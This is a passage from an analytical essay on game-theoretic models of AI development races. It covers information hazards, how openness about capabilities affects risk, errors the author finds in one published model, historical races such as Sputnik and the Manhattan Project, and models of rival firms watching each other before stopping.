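It would be hard to build a policy on this exception, because it applies only to technologies in which skill matters far more than risk-taking, and only if firms keep their capabilities secret. Armstrong and colleagues thought that splitting up a team would help only in very specific situations, and even then someone would have to ensure that the two halves did not remember each other's capabilities.

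### Information hazards

*Racing to the Precipice* describes its result as a special case of an information hazard: "we'd be better off not knowing". Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined this as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help somebody to cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is an obvious example. The race model is a less obvious one, because the teams learn only how capable they are relative to each other, not how to build anything.

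The closest of Bostrom's categories of information hazard is the "unveiling hazard", in which an arrangement works only while people share a certain ignorance. One of his examples is insurance. People who don't know which of them will fall ill have a selfish reason to pay into a common fund, but those who learn that they will stay healthy no longer do. Another is cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when the players don't know which round is the last. The two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2 fit this pattern well, since they are perfectly careful until they learn from a test how capable they are.

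Bostrom's paper catalogues such harms without weighing them against the benefits of knowledge, so it is not an argument for secrecy. He also points out that secrecy can backfire, because an adversary who notices somebody hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. Publishing a warning lets defenders protect themselves, for instance by patching vulnerable software. But advanced labs make such discoveries more often, so a rival that reads the warning may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up.

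In Ding's worked example, 70 per cent of the labs with a finding they could publish as a warning are advanced, and the rival wants to speed up if it thinks the chance of facing an advanced lab is above 60 per cent. Advanced labs lose more when a rival speeds up, so they keep quiet more often. When labs get a moderate outside reward for reporting, 18 per cent of the advanced labs with a finding publish it, compared with 28 per cent of the others. The rival allows for this difference but still speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings. The warnings nevertheless slightly lower the overall chance of an accident, because the defenders' work reduces the risk by more than the rival's haste adds to it. With a much larger reward, the rival speeds up after every warning and the chance of an accident rises.

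Ding's model is more favourable to disclosure than the 2013 one. If labs get no outside reward and gain from a warning only a lower risk of an accident that would hurt them too, voluntary warnings always make an accident less likely on balance, because a lab that expected the rival's haste to do more harm than the defenders could undo would say nothing. Ding also finds that if labs with the moderate reward can choose to tell defenders in confidence, the rival speeds up after only 8 per cent of the remaining public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large.

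Some evidence suggests that labs react to news of rivals' progress. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The head of OpenAI called the presentation "fear-based marketing", which suggests that he saw the warning at least partly as an advertisement. Ding notes that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Mathematics offers a clearer case. OpenAI reported that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. News of a rival's progress can therefore redirect a lab's research quickly, but this case gives no evidence about whether labs give up safety when they react this way.

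### Openness about what?

Bostrom applied these worries to AI in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He argued that the effects of openness depend on whether a developer is open about its code and scientific ideas, data, safety techniques, capabilities, or goals and plans.

He worried most about code and scientific ideas. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front when very advanced AI arrives. The leader then loses the option of pausing. If a method for controlling a new system takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works, a developer with a year's lead can finish it and still be first, but one with a month's lead would fall behind, possibly to someone less careful. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower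 than the unsafe one.

Sharing code resembles the public-information case of the 2013 model, where the leader's safety is its lead divided by e. But sharing code shrinks the lead, whereas publishing capabilities only lets both teams see its size.

Bostrom was undecided on openness about capabilities. He thought it would help society prepare for advanced AI and put more effort into controlling it if the danger looked close. It would also let a government see when it needed to step in to keep control of a leading project. But he also cited the 2013 result that transparency about capabilities would, on average, make the race worse even if it helped nobody to build AI.

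He was much more positive about other kinds of openness. He thought openness about safety techniques was plainly good, provided it did not reveal too much else, and that openness about goals and plans could build trust and ease the pressure to cut corners. Although he was one of the three people who showed that ignorance is safest in their model, he favored keeping only some things from rivals, mostly near the end of the race.

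### What the result depends on

The risks in the tables are averages over all the capabilities the teams might have. They are the right figures for choosing a disclosure rule before the race starts, but they can mislead anyone who already knows something about the racers. For example, with two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, a leader with capability 1 chooses a safety level of 0.5 when information is private, so the risk is 50 per cent. If capabilities become public, the risk falls to 10 per cent if the laggard's capability is 0.1 but rises to 90 per cent if it is 0.9.

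With these values, publication lowers the risk in exactly half of all possible races, those in which the laggard is less than half as capable as the leader. The average risk still rises, because very small leads are extremely dangerous, while the winner is already fully safe at a lead of 1 and a larger lead can't reduce the risk further. Bostrom suggested that a trusted neutral party might monitor organisations' progress. Such a monitor could try to announce only the wide gaps, but developers would soon realise that silence meant a close race.

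A more practical objection is that nobody can choose the no-information case, which is the safest. In that case the teams do not know even their own capabilities, but a developer that keeps its test results secret still knows them. Secrecy therefore leads to private information, which is sometimes safer than public information and sometimes more dangerous. Today's developers are somewhere between private and public information, because they can test each other's released models but not the ones still inside the labs. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models this with a deployment lag, so that rivals can observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay.

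Self-knowledge can also make a contest less dangerous. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) studies a confrontation between two similar parties, such as two states in a crisis, that lasts until one gives way or a disaster ruins both. Each party has a private estimate of what it would gain by prevailing. If both estimates become more accurate, the risk of disaster falls. Suppose that giving way safely is worth 1, and that each party's estimate of its extra gain from prevailing could be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. The risk of disaster is then about 16 per cent, by the paper's equilibrium formula. If better information spreads the estimates between 0 and 1, with the same average, the risk is about 13 per cent. The risk falls because a party that learns it has little to gain gives way sooner, and only one party has to give way to end the danger. This outweighs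 the added risk from a party that learns it has a lot to gain and holds out for longer.

The two results do not contradict each other, because these parties learn what winning is worth to them, while the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 race learn how likely they are to win. The effect of bad news depends heavily on what a player can do in response. In the crisis, a party with little at stake can end the danger by leaving, but in the race, the danger continues among the remaining teams after a weak team drops out. If the weak team stays in, its best chance of winning is to take more risk. A real developer that discovers it is far behind might drop out or take more risk.

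Secrecy has drawbacks that the model leaves out. In the model, each team chooses its safety level and knows exactly what it is. Real developers can be wrong about how safe their systems are, and Bostrom thought they could deceive themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because they get more objective feedback on capability. If so, letting outside experts examine a system would improve safety more than it would speed up the race, at least where the experts could do this without passing on how to build the system.

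The teams in the model also cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues conceded in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust and so make an agreement harder to reach when the teams need one. This concession is important because an agreement to take full safety precautions, if every team kept to it, would remove the risk whatever the teams knew about each other.

Even without an agreement, a modest gain in trust could outweigh the harm from publishing capabilities. For two teams with enmity (e) of 1 and µ = 1, the risk is 67 per cent whether information is private or public, so publication is worthwhile if it lowers enmity at all. With µ = 2, it has to lower enmity from 1 to about 0.76. It is uncertain whether publication would lower enmity, since a developer that learns its rival is close behind may well trust it less.

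The results also depend heavily on two other assumptions. Each team chooses its safety level once, so no team can respond to what another does. The team with the higher score also wins for certain, however small the difference, so in a close race the team that is behind has a strong incentive to cut safety, which increases the danger for everyone. In the abstract of the 2016 journal version, Armstrong and colleagues offered their results as a guide to safer development only if those results held in more realistic models. An obvious way to make the model more realistic is to let the team that is slightly behind win some of the time.

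## The case that openness about capabilities can make a race safer

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager changed the 2013 model so that a team slightly behind can sometimes win. They concluded that a race is safer when both sides know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless a team with a small lead is very likely to win. They identified a real benefit of openness, but the mathematics behind their conclusion appears to contain an error.

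### How much a small lead is worth

Their model has two states that compete to build a powerful military technology, such as an advanced AI system. Capabilities, safety levels and payoffs work as in 2013, and a state's performance is again its capability minus its safety level. But a state that leads by D in performance now wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−mD)),

where exp is the exponential function and m is decisiveness. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time when m is 1, 62 per cent when m is 5 and 95 per cent when m is 30. As m grows without limit, the leader's victory becomes certain and the model turns back into the 2013 one. (Polborn's m measures the same thing, but for a percentage lead, so the values in the two models aren't comparable.)

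Luck clearly matters in research. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager give the example of Enrico Fermi, who was the first to use graphite to slow neutrons. Soviet scientists, who were behind in the race for the atomic bomb, had already discovered that graphite would work but failed to apply it.

How decisive an AI race is depends on how well developers know what it takes to build transformative AI. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the work, suggests that decisiveness, m, would be high if developers could succeed by running known methods on more computing power, because whoever had the most would probably get there first. If they still had to find the right algorithm among many candidates, m would be lower.

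When m is low, a state gains little by cutting safety. Take two equally capable states that know they are equal, and suppose both choose s. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cost is ε/2, because half the time it would have won anyway. Gain and cost are equal when

s = 2/(me),

up to a maximum of 1. With e = 0.9, the two states choose a safety level of 0.44 if m is 5, 0.22 if m is 10 and 0.11 if m is 20. In the 2013 model they would choose 0.

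If m is low enough, it doesn't matter what the states know. Suppose both are fully safe and one has a chance p of winning. If that state cuts safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by less than mεp. This adds less than mεpe to its expected payoff, while the cut in safety subtracts εp. So if m × e is 1 or less, neither state gains by cutting safety, whether it is ahead, behind or doesn't know which. With e = 0.9, this holds when m is about 1.1 or less.

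Roussel and colleagues apply the same kind of contest to states that either race or pause. The earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which racing alone was worth 0.57 and a joint pause 0.50, corresponds to an m of 10. If m is 5, racing alone is worth only 0.48, so the game becomes a stag hunt even though neither state's view of the stakes has changed. Each state would still need to be fairly confident, about 70 per cent sure, that the other would pause before pausing became its better choice.

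### What states do when they see the gap

When capabilities become public, states learn how close they are to their rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this makes the race safer when states are far apart and more dangerous when they are nearly level, so the overall effect of openness depends on which of the two matters more.

The table shows both effects for m = 5 and e = 0.9, using the equilibrium conditions in the 2022 draft.

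| Lead in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 50% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 70% | 41% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.34 | 84% | 10% |

If m is 10, the risk is 78 per cent instead of 56 when the states are level, but still only about 9 per cent when one has a lead of 1. Luck therefore helps most in close races, which made openness so dangerous in the 2013 model.

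Emery-Xu and colleagues say that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but in the table only the leader does. The laggard becomes slightly more reckless as it falls further behind, and the risk drops because the leader can be careful and usually wins. A laggard cannot leave the race in this model, which therefore omits the most natural benefit of openness, that a state with no real chance might give up.

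In Ding's model, a lab's warning can speed up a rival that could still catch up, but if the lab's lead were insurmountable, the same news would discourage the rival from investing. A lab with an insurmountable lead might therefore make the race safer by proving that it has one, though it would have to be sure that its rival also saw the lead as insurmountable.

### Private or public information

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the information conditions by averaging the risk over all the capabilities the two states might have. Their main simulation uses µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9. The private and public figures for m = 4 and m = 7 below come from the 2022 draft, and the others follow from the formulas in the two models.

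| Decisiveness (m) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 36% | 31% |
| 7 | 7% | 45% | 47% |
| No limit (2013 model) | 20% | 49% | 49% |

Private information is more dangerous than public information when m is low, but less dangerous once m passes about 6. The proposed explanation is that states with public information respond quickly when luck starts to matter more. If they are far apart, they can see that cutting corners would achieve little. A state with private information never learns that its rival is out of reach, so it keeps taking risks in case the race is close.

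Having no information is the safest condition in every row. With no information, both states choose

s = µ/(2eq),

where q is the probability that a rival's capability, adjusted for luck, falls between 0 and µ. In the 2013 model q is 1, and the more luck matters, the smaller q becomes and the safer the states are. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer a proof that this condition is always at least as safe as private information. As in the 2013 model, however, nobody could choose this condition in practice.

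They also prove that risk rises with m under no information and private information, except where the risk is zero. Under public information, they prove only that the risk is higher when m is unlimited than when it is close to zero. In their simulations, the risk under public information rises steeply until m is about 20 and then falls slightly. It probably falls because a reckless laggard still wins occasionally when m is 20 but never does in the 2013 model.

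The threshold of 6 is specific to this example. With µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, private and public information are equally dangerous under the 2013 formulas, at 49.5 per cent. Emery-Xu and colleagues mark this equality on the graph in their August 2023 working paper. With a larger µ, public information would be more dangerous even when m is unlimited.

### Errors in the mathematics

The article also gives a general condition for public information to be the more dangerous when m is unlimited:

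µ > ((e + 1)³ + e²)/(3e).

The cube should be a square. By the 2013 formulas for two teams, the risk with public information simplifies to e/µ − e²/(3µ²) when µ is at least e. The risk with private information is (e + 1)²/(3µ²) when µ is at least e + 1. The first is larger than the second when

µ > ((e + 1)² + e²)/(3e).

The printed version makes openness look safer than it is. When enmity (e) is 0.9, it implies that private information is more dangerous than public information until µ reaches 2.84. The correct threshold is 1.64. When µ is 2.4, for example, the risk is 33 per cent with public information and 21 per cent with private information. Because the correct threshold is below e + 1, public information is more dangerous at this level of enmity for every µ to which the formula applies. The 2022 draft contains the same error, but the simulations do not depend on it.

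A second error appears to be more serious, because it affects the private-information column of the table. To work out how careful a state will be when it knows only its own capability, Emery-Xu and colleagues must calculate its chance of winning. They assume that a state wins whenever its capability exceeds its rival's capability plus luck. But in the contest they describe, luck is added to performance, which is the capability a state has left after giving some up for safety. Strong states give up part of their advantage for safety, so performances are closer together than capabilities are. Their derivation leaves this out, so it understates how careful states would choose to be.

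If the formula described an equilibrium, no state could do better by departing from it while its rival followed it. When m = 4, µ = 1.44 and e = 1, the formula gives a state of average capability a safety level of 0.49. If its rival follows the formula, that state does better by choosing about 0.57, so the formula does not describe an equilibrium.

A rough numerical solution of the contest as stated, with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, gives a private-information risk of about 23 per cent when m is 4 and 38 per cent when m is 7. The same method reproduces the published figures for public information (31 and 47 per cent). Private information is therefore safer at both values, and the ordering does not switch between them. A state that doesn't know its rival's capability has to allow for a wide range of rivals, and a small cut in safety would change the result against only a few of them. When two states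 know they are level, each faces the rival against whom a small cut is most likely to change the result.

Luck may even weaken the case for openness. When e and µ are both 0.5, openness lowers the risk from 78 per cent to 67 per cent in the 2013 model. If m is 8, the risk is roughly 43 per cent with or without openness. These few calculated points make the article's main claim about openness doubtful, along with its advice to reveal capabilities early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, and conceal them near the end. They are not a general proof, and luck might still strengthen the case for openness at other values.

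The 2013 model already contained a stronger case for openness, which depends on low enmity instead of luck. For example, with µ = 1 and enmity e = 0.1, the risk is 10 per cent if capabilities are public and 39 per cent if they are private. This suggests that allies gain more than enemies from telling each other how advanced they are.

In their forum summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues advised readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including their own, and to test its assumptions against real races. They also noted that leading AI labs published their results and still invested heavily in safety, which they thought contradicted the 2013 model. They attributed this to uncertainty about the route to advanced AI, but low enmity, regulation or concern for reputation could explain it equally well.

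### When the loser can also cause a disaster

In the model so far, only the winner's safety level matters. But a state can have an accident without winning. In 1979, a Soviet biological weapons laboratory released anthrax that killed people in Sverdlovsk. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore define overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's and loser's safety levels, with weight γ on the winner's.

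The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's care counts for more. With no information, µ = 1.44, e = 0.9 and m = 5, the risk is about 1 per cent if only the winner's care counts and about 46 per cent if both states' care counts equally. In the equal case, half the benefit of a state's care comes when its rival wins, and a state with so much enmity places little value on a safe victory for its rival. Carbon emissions pose the same problem, because each country pays for its own cuts but shares the benefit with everyone.

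The loser also tends to be the weaker and less careful state, so giving its choices more weight directly adds to the danger. Weak states partly offset this by becoming more careful if enmity is below its maximum, because their safety now matters even when they lose. Some of the danger then shifts to moderately capable states. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that in such a race policymakers should pay more attention to the capable states, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader.

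Like Polborn's model, this version seems closer to present-day AI than one in which only the winner's safety counts. It also makes enmity more harmful. Even when only the winner's safety counts, two equal states that know they are equal are fully safe only if e is at most 2/m, which is 0.4 when m is 5 and 0.25 when m is 8. When the race was decisive and both states' safety counted, the risk in simulations with a µ of 0.72 approached its maximum at quite low levels of enmity.

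Enmity can be high because two states are old rivals, or because the technology would give the winner a great deal of power over the loser. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that even bitter rivals would be unlikely to take great risks to build a slightly better fighter jet. But if states expect AI to change the balance of power, it could create enmity between those that had little before.

Another extension of the model lets states differ in how much they care about avoiding a disaster. The less they care on average, the higher the risk, whatever they know about each other. A careful state also becomes less careful when it faces a careless one, because it would otherwise be more likely to lose. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies care more about avoiding disasters than autocracies do, since research on wars finds that democracies take more care to limit casualties. That research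 is indirect evidence about technology races, and their main example of a state that put speed before safety is a democracy, the United States.

### Historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of information with four cases, which they sort by whether capabilities were public and whether the gap behind a capable leader was small or large.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
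| **Private information** | South Africa's nuclear weapons: low risk | 1950s missile race: high risk |
| **Public information** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The main example of dangerous secrecy is the Cold War missile race. In October 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States tested its first intercontinental missile in 1958 and built quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. In the model's terms, a state that wrongly thought it was weak took risks it would not have taken if capabilities had been public.

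Later events do not fit this explanation. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built nearly all of them after learning that it was ahead. The case also concerns how many missiles each side built, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues present their model as one of races to develop new and dangerous technology, which they distinguish from races to accumulate weapons. The case is a weak test of the model because they have explained it in two very different ways. In the August 2023 working paper, Soviet leaders knew that they were ahead and could therefore take their time. In the published article, Soviet leaders exaggerated in the hope that the United States would give up.

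The space race is the article's example of dangerous openness. Before October 1957, each side knew that the other had a satellite programme, but the United States underestimated Soviet progress and President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik that month, the United States hurried its own programme. An American launch failed in December, and another succeeded in January 1958. This is good evidence that a public demonstration can make a rival go faster, but weaker evidence about safety, because the article does not show which precautions the Americans dropped, and a failed satellite launch endangers few people.

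Sputnik and Khrushchev's boast also date from the same month and involve the same two countries. The article treats Sputnik as a small gap that everyone could see and the boast as a large gap that nobody could verify. Both descriptions are defensible, but they would have been hard to choose without already knowing how each race turned out.

South Africa's nuclear programme is meant to show that secrecy can prevent a race. The country worked on nuclear weapons from 1971, completed its first in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, before dismantling the programme. The United States was suspicious and stopped exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa, but no rival started a weapons programme in response. Secrecy may well have helped, but it isn't clear which country would have raced against South Africa if the programme had been public. South Africa was also far behind both superpowers, so it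 is an odd example of a small gap between rivals.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the argument goes, most countries know they are far behind the nuclear powers and so settle for peaceful nuclear technology. Argentina and Brazil, for instance, had the technical ability to build a bomb but chose not to. North Korea did start a weapons programme, which Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute to greater enmity. However, the treaty also gives its members access to technology in return for restraint, and a country that broke it would risk severe retaliation. Either incentive could explain the restraint without public information about capabilities. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models this kind of exchange between a leader and a laggard as a separate reason for restraint. The example is also hard to reconcile with the contest model, in which a laggard that knows it is far behind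 a hated rival takes large risks.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, illustrates decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb. Spending rose to 0.4 per cent of the country's economic output by 1944. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed this was improbable, but he and his colleagues were still worried when they carried out the first test in 1945.

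This is the most relevant of the cases, because the feared accident would have killed everyone, including the people who caused it. But enmity towards Germany rose at about the same time as m changed, because the United States entered the war in December 1941. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same project to illustrate the effects of enmity. They also note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. A race model can't easily explain those risks, because the project no longer had a rival to beat.

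To estimate m, they use people's expectations about the speed and certainty of progress. This is a doubtful measure for AI. In 2023 they cited a survey in which experts gave a 50 per cent chance of AI surpassing people at all jobs by 2060, and they warned that hype about rapid progress could make states take needless risks. AI has since advanced much faster than that forecast suggested. Yet fast progress does not by itself make a race decisive. If several developers are improving quickly and often overtake each other, a small lead today may be a poor guide to who will be ahead in a year.

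The cases show that the effects in the model could happen, and Sputnik shows that news of a rival's success can speed a country up. But the cases can't show how often openness makes races safer, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate the model. A proper test would start from a list of technology races chosen without regard to the outcome, and compare the precautions each side took before and after it learned about its rival.

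Khrushchev's boast also illustrates that real states choose what to reveal and can bluff. In the model, public information is always true and nobody decides whether to release it. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest studying states that disclose information voluntarily or spy on each other. They add that information may play a different role where states can make agreements, because each could then make its restraint depend on what it sees the other do.

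## The case that firms will hold back if they can see each other do so

In the one-shot models, each developer chooses its safety level once and never sees what its rival chose, so nobody can hold back on condition that others do the same. Fudenberg and Koh model two races in which each firm can watch the other and respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops developing can never start again, while in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down and speed up whenever they like. In both models, two firms that badly want to beat each other can still hold back, but only if the danger is large compared with the profits from going on, and usually only if each learns quickly enough what the other is doing.

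### Where a race stops

The two firms in *Racing to Ruin* develop at the same fixed speed until they stop, so a firm's technology level is the time it has spent developing. Each firm earns profits both while developing and after it stops, and these profits rise with its own level and fall with its rival's. The hazard rate depends on the level of the more advanced firm and drops to zero once both firms have stopped.

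A firm should continue development while the proportional gain in its future profits is larger than the hazard rate, because it would lose all of those profits in a disaster.

In one of the paper's examples, the firms compete for shares of a market. The prize a firm can win grows at the rate β as its technology advances, γ is how strongly its share responds to a lead, and the hazard starts at λ₀ and grows at the rate κ. Take β = 0.3, γ = 1, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4. If the rival stands still at the same level, the firm gains at the rate

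β + γ/2 = 0.8,

where 0.3 comes from the larger prize and 0.5 from taking some of the rival's share. The hazard at level t is 0.2 × exp(0.4t), which reaches 0.8 when

t = ln(0.8/0.2)/0.4 ≈ 3.47.

This is the upper bound. The lower bound is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had stayed at the starting level. Such a firm already has most of the market, so it has less left to take. Its gain, β + γ/(exp(γt) + 1), falls as the hazard rises, and the two are equal at a level of about 1.91, where both are 0.43.

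If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the more advanced firm stops somewhere between the floor and the ceiling in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. To see why neither firm goes past the ceiling, suppose firm A stops at 3.47. If firm B went on alone, its next step would raise its profits at a rate of 0.8 but expose them to a hazard of 0.8, so it would gain nothing. Every later step would be worse, because B would have less of A's share left to take and the hazard would be higher. B therefore stops too, which ends the danger.

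If A stops at 3.47, it knows that B will follow and that it will keep its profits in safety. If A goes on, the best it can hope for is that B stands still, since any progress by B would reduce A's profits and might prolong the danger. Even then, A would do worse than if it had stopped. A therefore stops, and by the same reasoning so does B. Each needs to know only that the other will see it stop, so they don't need to exchange promises. The argument also works with more than two firms, because each firm that stops knows that the others will see it and reach the same conclusion in turn.

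Below the ceiling, a firm that stops cannot count on its rival to stop too. In the example, the firms would do best to stop together at about 1.01, because beyond that point continuing the race adds more danger than profit for each. But if A stopped there, B would carry on alone to about 2.34. A would then have a smaller market share and still face the danger from B's work.

With these numbers and a discount rate of 0.1, both firms reach the ceiling in every equilibrium. By then, the chance that a disaster has happened is 78 per cent, compared with 22 per cent if they had stopped at 1.01. Stopping there would also have made each firm's expected payoff about 45 per cent higher. So seeing each other limits the race, but the limit can be dangerously high.

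The ceiling rises with γ, the reward for being ahead. If γ were 0, the firms would have no share to compete for, and the floor and ceiling would both be 1.01. If γ were 2, the ceiling would be 4.68, although firms might then stop at different points below it. A more dangerous technology lowers both limits. If the hazard starts at 0.4 instead of 0.2, the ceiling falls to 1.73, and the total risk of a race that stops there is 63 per cent. This is lower than with a starting hazard of 0.2, even though the technology is twice as dangerous at every level, because the firms stop much sooner.

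The model also suggests that a single race can resemble both of the small games described at the start. Below the ceiling, a firm wants to continue even if its rival has stopped, as in a prisoner's dilemma, while above it a firm wants to stop if its rival does, as in a stag hunt. In the example, both firms would rather stop together than keep racing from 1.01 onwards, but until they reach 3.47, each would break an agreement to stop if it could. Demis Hassabis's conditional support for a pause would fit either game.

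### When news of a stop arrives late

Fudenberg and Koh next add a detection lag of random length. During the lag, the firm that has stopped falls behind and is still exposed to the danger from its rival's work.

They study the lag with a simpler example, in which the firms have already reached the ceiling. Each firm's profits grow at a rate of 0.5 while it develops and shrink at a rate of 0.25 while its rival develops. The hazard is constant at 1, so a race ends in disaster after one unit of time on average. The firms discount the future at a rate of 0.1. Relative to its current profits, a firm's future is worth

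- 10 if both firms stop now,
- 1.18 if both race until there is a disaster, and
- 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does.

The value of stopping first depends on how soon the rival finds out. It is 4.68 if the average lag is one unit of time and falls to 1.18, the same as racing, if the average lag is 15 units. With a longer lag, neither firm gains by stopping first, so racing forever is an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. But both firms stopping at once is still an equilibrium as well.

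A lag of 15 units is long in a race that lasts only one unit on average. If a firm stopped first, its rival would have about a 6 per cent chance of noticing before a disaster. The firm would accept those odds because racing is almost worthless to it. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, the longest acceptable lag would fall to 7 units, so firms need to find out sooner that a rival has stopped when the technology is less dangerous.

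With a shorter lag, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping, though perhaps not immediately. Each would like the other to stop first, because the second firm to stop gains a small lead before it learns that its rival has stopped. The result is a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides suffer until one gives way. When detection is fast, a firm gains little by holding out, while every moment of delay harms both firms considerably. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the firms then overshoot the ceiling by an amount of about the same order as the detection lag. Their proof covers only quite fast detection, which in this example means an average lag below about 0.05, so the firms may overshoot by more with longer lags.

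### When a rival might never stop

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival will respond sensibly. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm is "rational" with probability p and otherwise "crazy", meaning it never stops. Neither firm knows its rival's type.

The word "crazy" also covers a firm that might refuse to stop because it sincerely believes the technology is harmless. Its rival has the same reason to fear it as to fear a mad firm, and the model treats the two alike, so p measures how far a firm trusts its rival to share its view of the danger and act on it.

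With an average detection lag of 2 and the other numbers unchanged, there are three zones of trust.

| Chance that the rival is rational | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | They race until there is a disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Either both stop at once or both race until there is a disaster |
| Above 17% | They may still race forever, but the probability has an upper limit that falls as trust rises |

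In the high-trust zone, the probability that two rational firms race forever has an upper limit that depends on p, the chance each firm gives that its rival is rational. The limit is (0.21 / odds)², where the odds are p/(1 − p) and 0.21 is their value at the edge of the zone. If p is 30 per cent, the odds are 0.43 and the limit is 24 per cent. If p is 50 per cent, the limit is about 4 per cent.

These thresholds are low because the technology in the example is so dangerous. A firm gives up only 0.44 (1.18 minus 0.74) by stopping when its rival never will, and it would gain much more if the rival responds. With a hazard of 0.6, the edge of the high-trust zone would be 13 per cent instead of 5 per cent, even with instant detection.

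The limits also apply only when both firms are rational. If each has a 50 per cent chance of being crazy, at least one of them is crazy three times out of four, and then a disaster is certain because a crazy firm will go on developing forever, whatever its rival does.

### How faster detection can make things worse

Faster detection has two opposing effects, because firms can coordinate in two ways, so it does not always help.

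One way for firms to stop racing is for one to stop first and hope that its rival follows. Faster detection makes this more attractive, because a rational rival will respond sooner. The other way is for both to stop on a date they both expect, such as today. Each firm is then tempted to race on until it confirms that its rival has stopped. Faster detection reduces the downside of waiting for confirmation, which makes it harder for the firms to stop together.

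Suppose that each firm thinks there is an 8.3 per cent chance that its rival is rational, and that both are supposed to stop today. If the rival is crazy, a firm gains 0.44 by waiting for confirmation instead of stopping today. The rival is crazy about 92 per cent of the time, so the average gain is 0.40. If the rival is rational, waiting leaves the firm worse off, because the danger continues until confirmation arrives.

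With an average lag of 4, waiting reduces the firm's payoff against a rational rival from 10 to 4.12. The average loss is 8.3 per cent of that reduction, or about 0.49, which is more than 0.40, so the firm stops on the agreed day. With an average lag of 2, waiting reduces the payoff only to 5.45, and the average loss is about 0.38, which is less than 0.40. The firm and its rival now both prefer to wait, so neither ever gets the confirmation it is waiting for.

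If the lag is even shorter, stopping first becomes better than racing. With a lag of 0.5, a firm that stops first gains about 5.1 over racing if its rival is rational. Even with such low trust, this gain averages 0.42, slightly more than the average loss of 0.40 to crazy rivals.

At this level of trust, the race therefore passes through three stages as detection improves:

- With an average lag above about 2.3, two rational firms may stop together, though they may also race.
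- Between 2.3 and about 0.56, they always race until there is a disaster.
- Below 0.56, they are no longer certain to race forever. They still won't stop together, because each would rather wait for confirmation, but one may stop first and the other follow when it hears the news.

This is an argument against half-measures in monitoring only when firms have little trust in each other. With a 50 per cent chance that the rival is rational, the firms are already in the high-trust zone when the lag is 2, and faster detection lowers the upper limit on the chance that they race forever. Even when the chance that the rival is rational is 8.3 per cent, the intermediate lags remove an opportunity to stop early that the firms might not have used anyway.

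The result also depends on the assumption that a firm must stop completely or not at all. Askell and colleagues suggested that companies could open up gradually and in step, so that nobody would gain much by cheating at any one stage. If two firms could each shut down a tenth of their work at a time, each might be able to confirm at every step that the other had done the same, without risking much. *Racing to Ruin* can't test this idea because its firms can't stop partway.

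### If the danger outlasts the race

*Racing to Ruin* also assumes that the danger disappears once both firms have stopped, and its ceiling depends heavily on this assumption. If a powerful system instead stays dangerous for as long as it exists, stopping only prevents the danger from growing.

Fudenberg and Koh sketch this case in an earlier version of the paper. A firm whose rival stands still should then stop when its proportional gain is no larger than

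λ′/(r + λ),

where λ is the current hazard, λ′ is the rate at which it is rising, and r is the discount rate. In the market-share example, λ′ is always 0.4 times λ, so this expression can never exceed 0.4. The gain from going on when the firms are level is 0.8. The ceiling that was at 3.47 therefore vanishes, and each firm wants to continue however dangerous the technology becomes.

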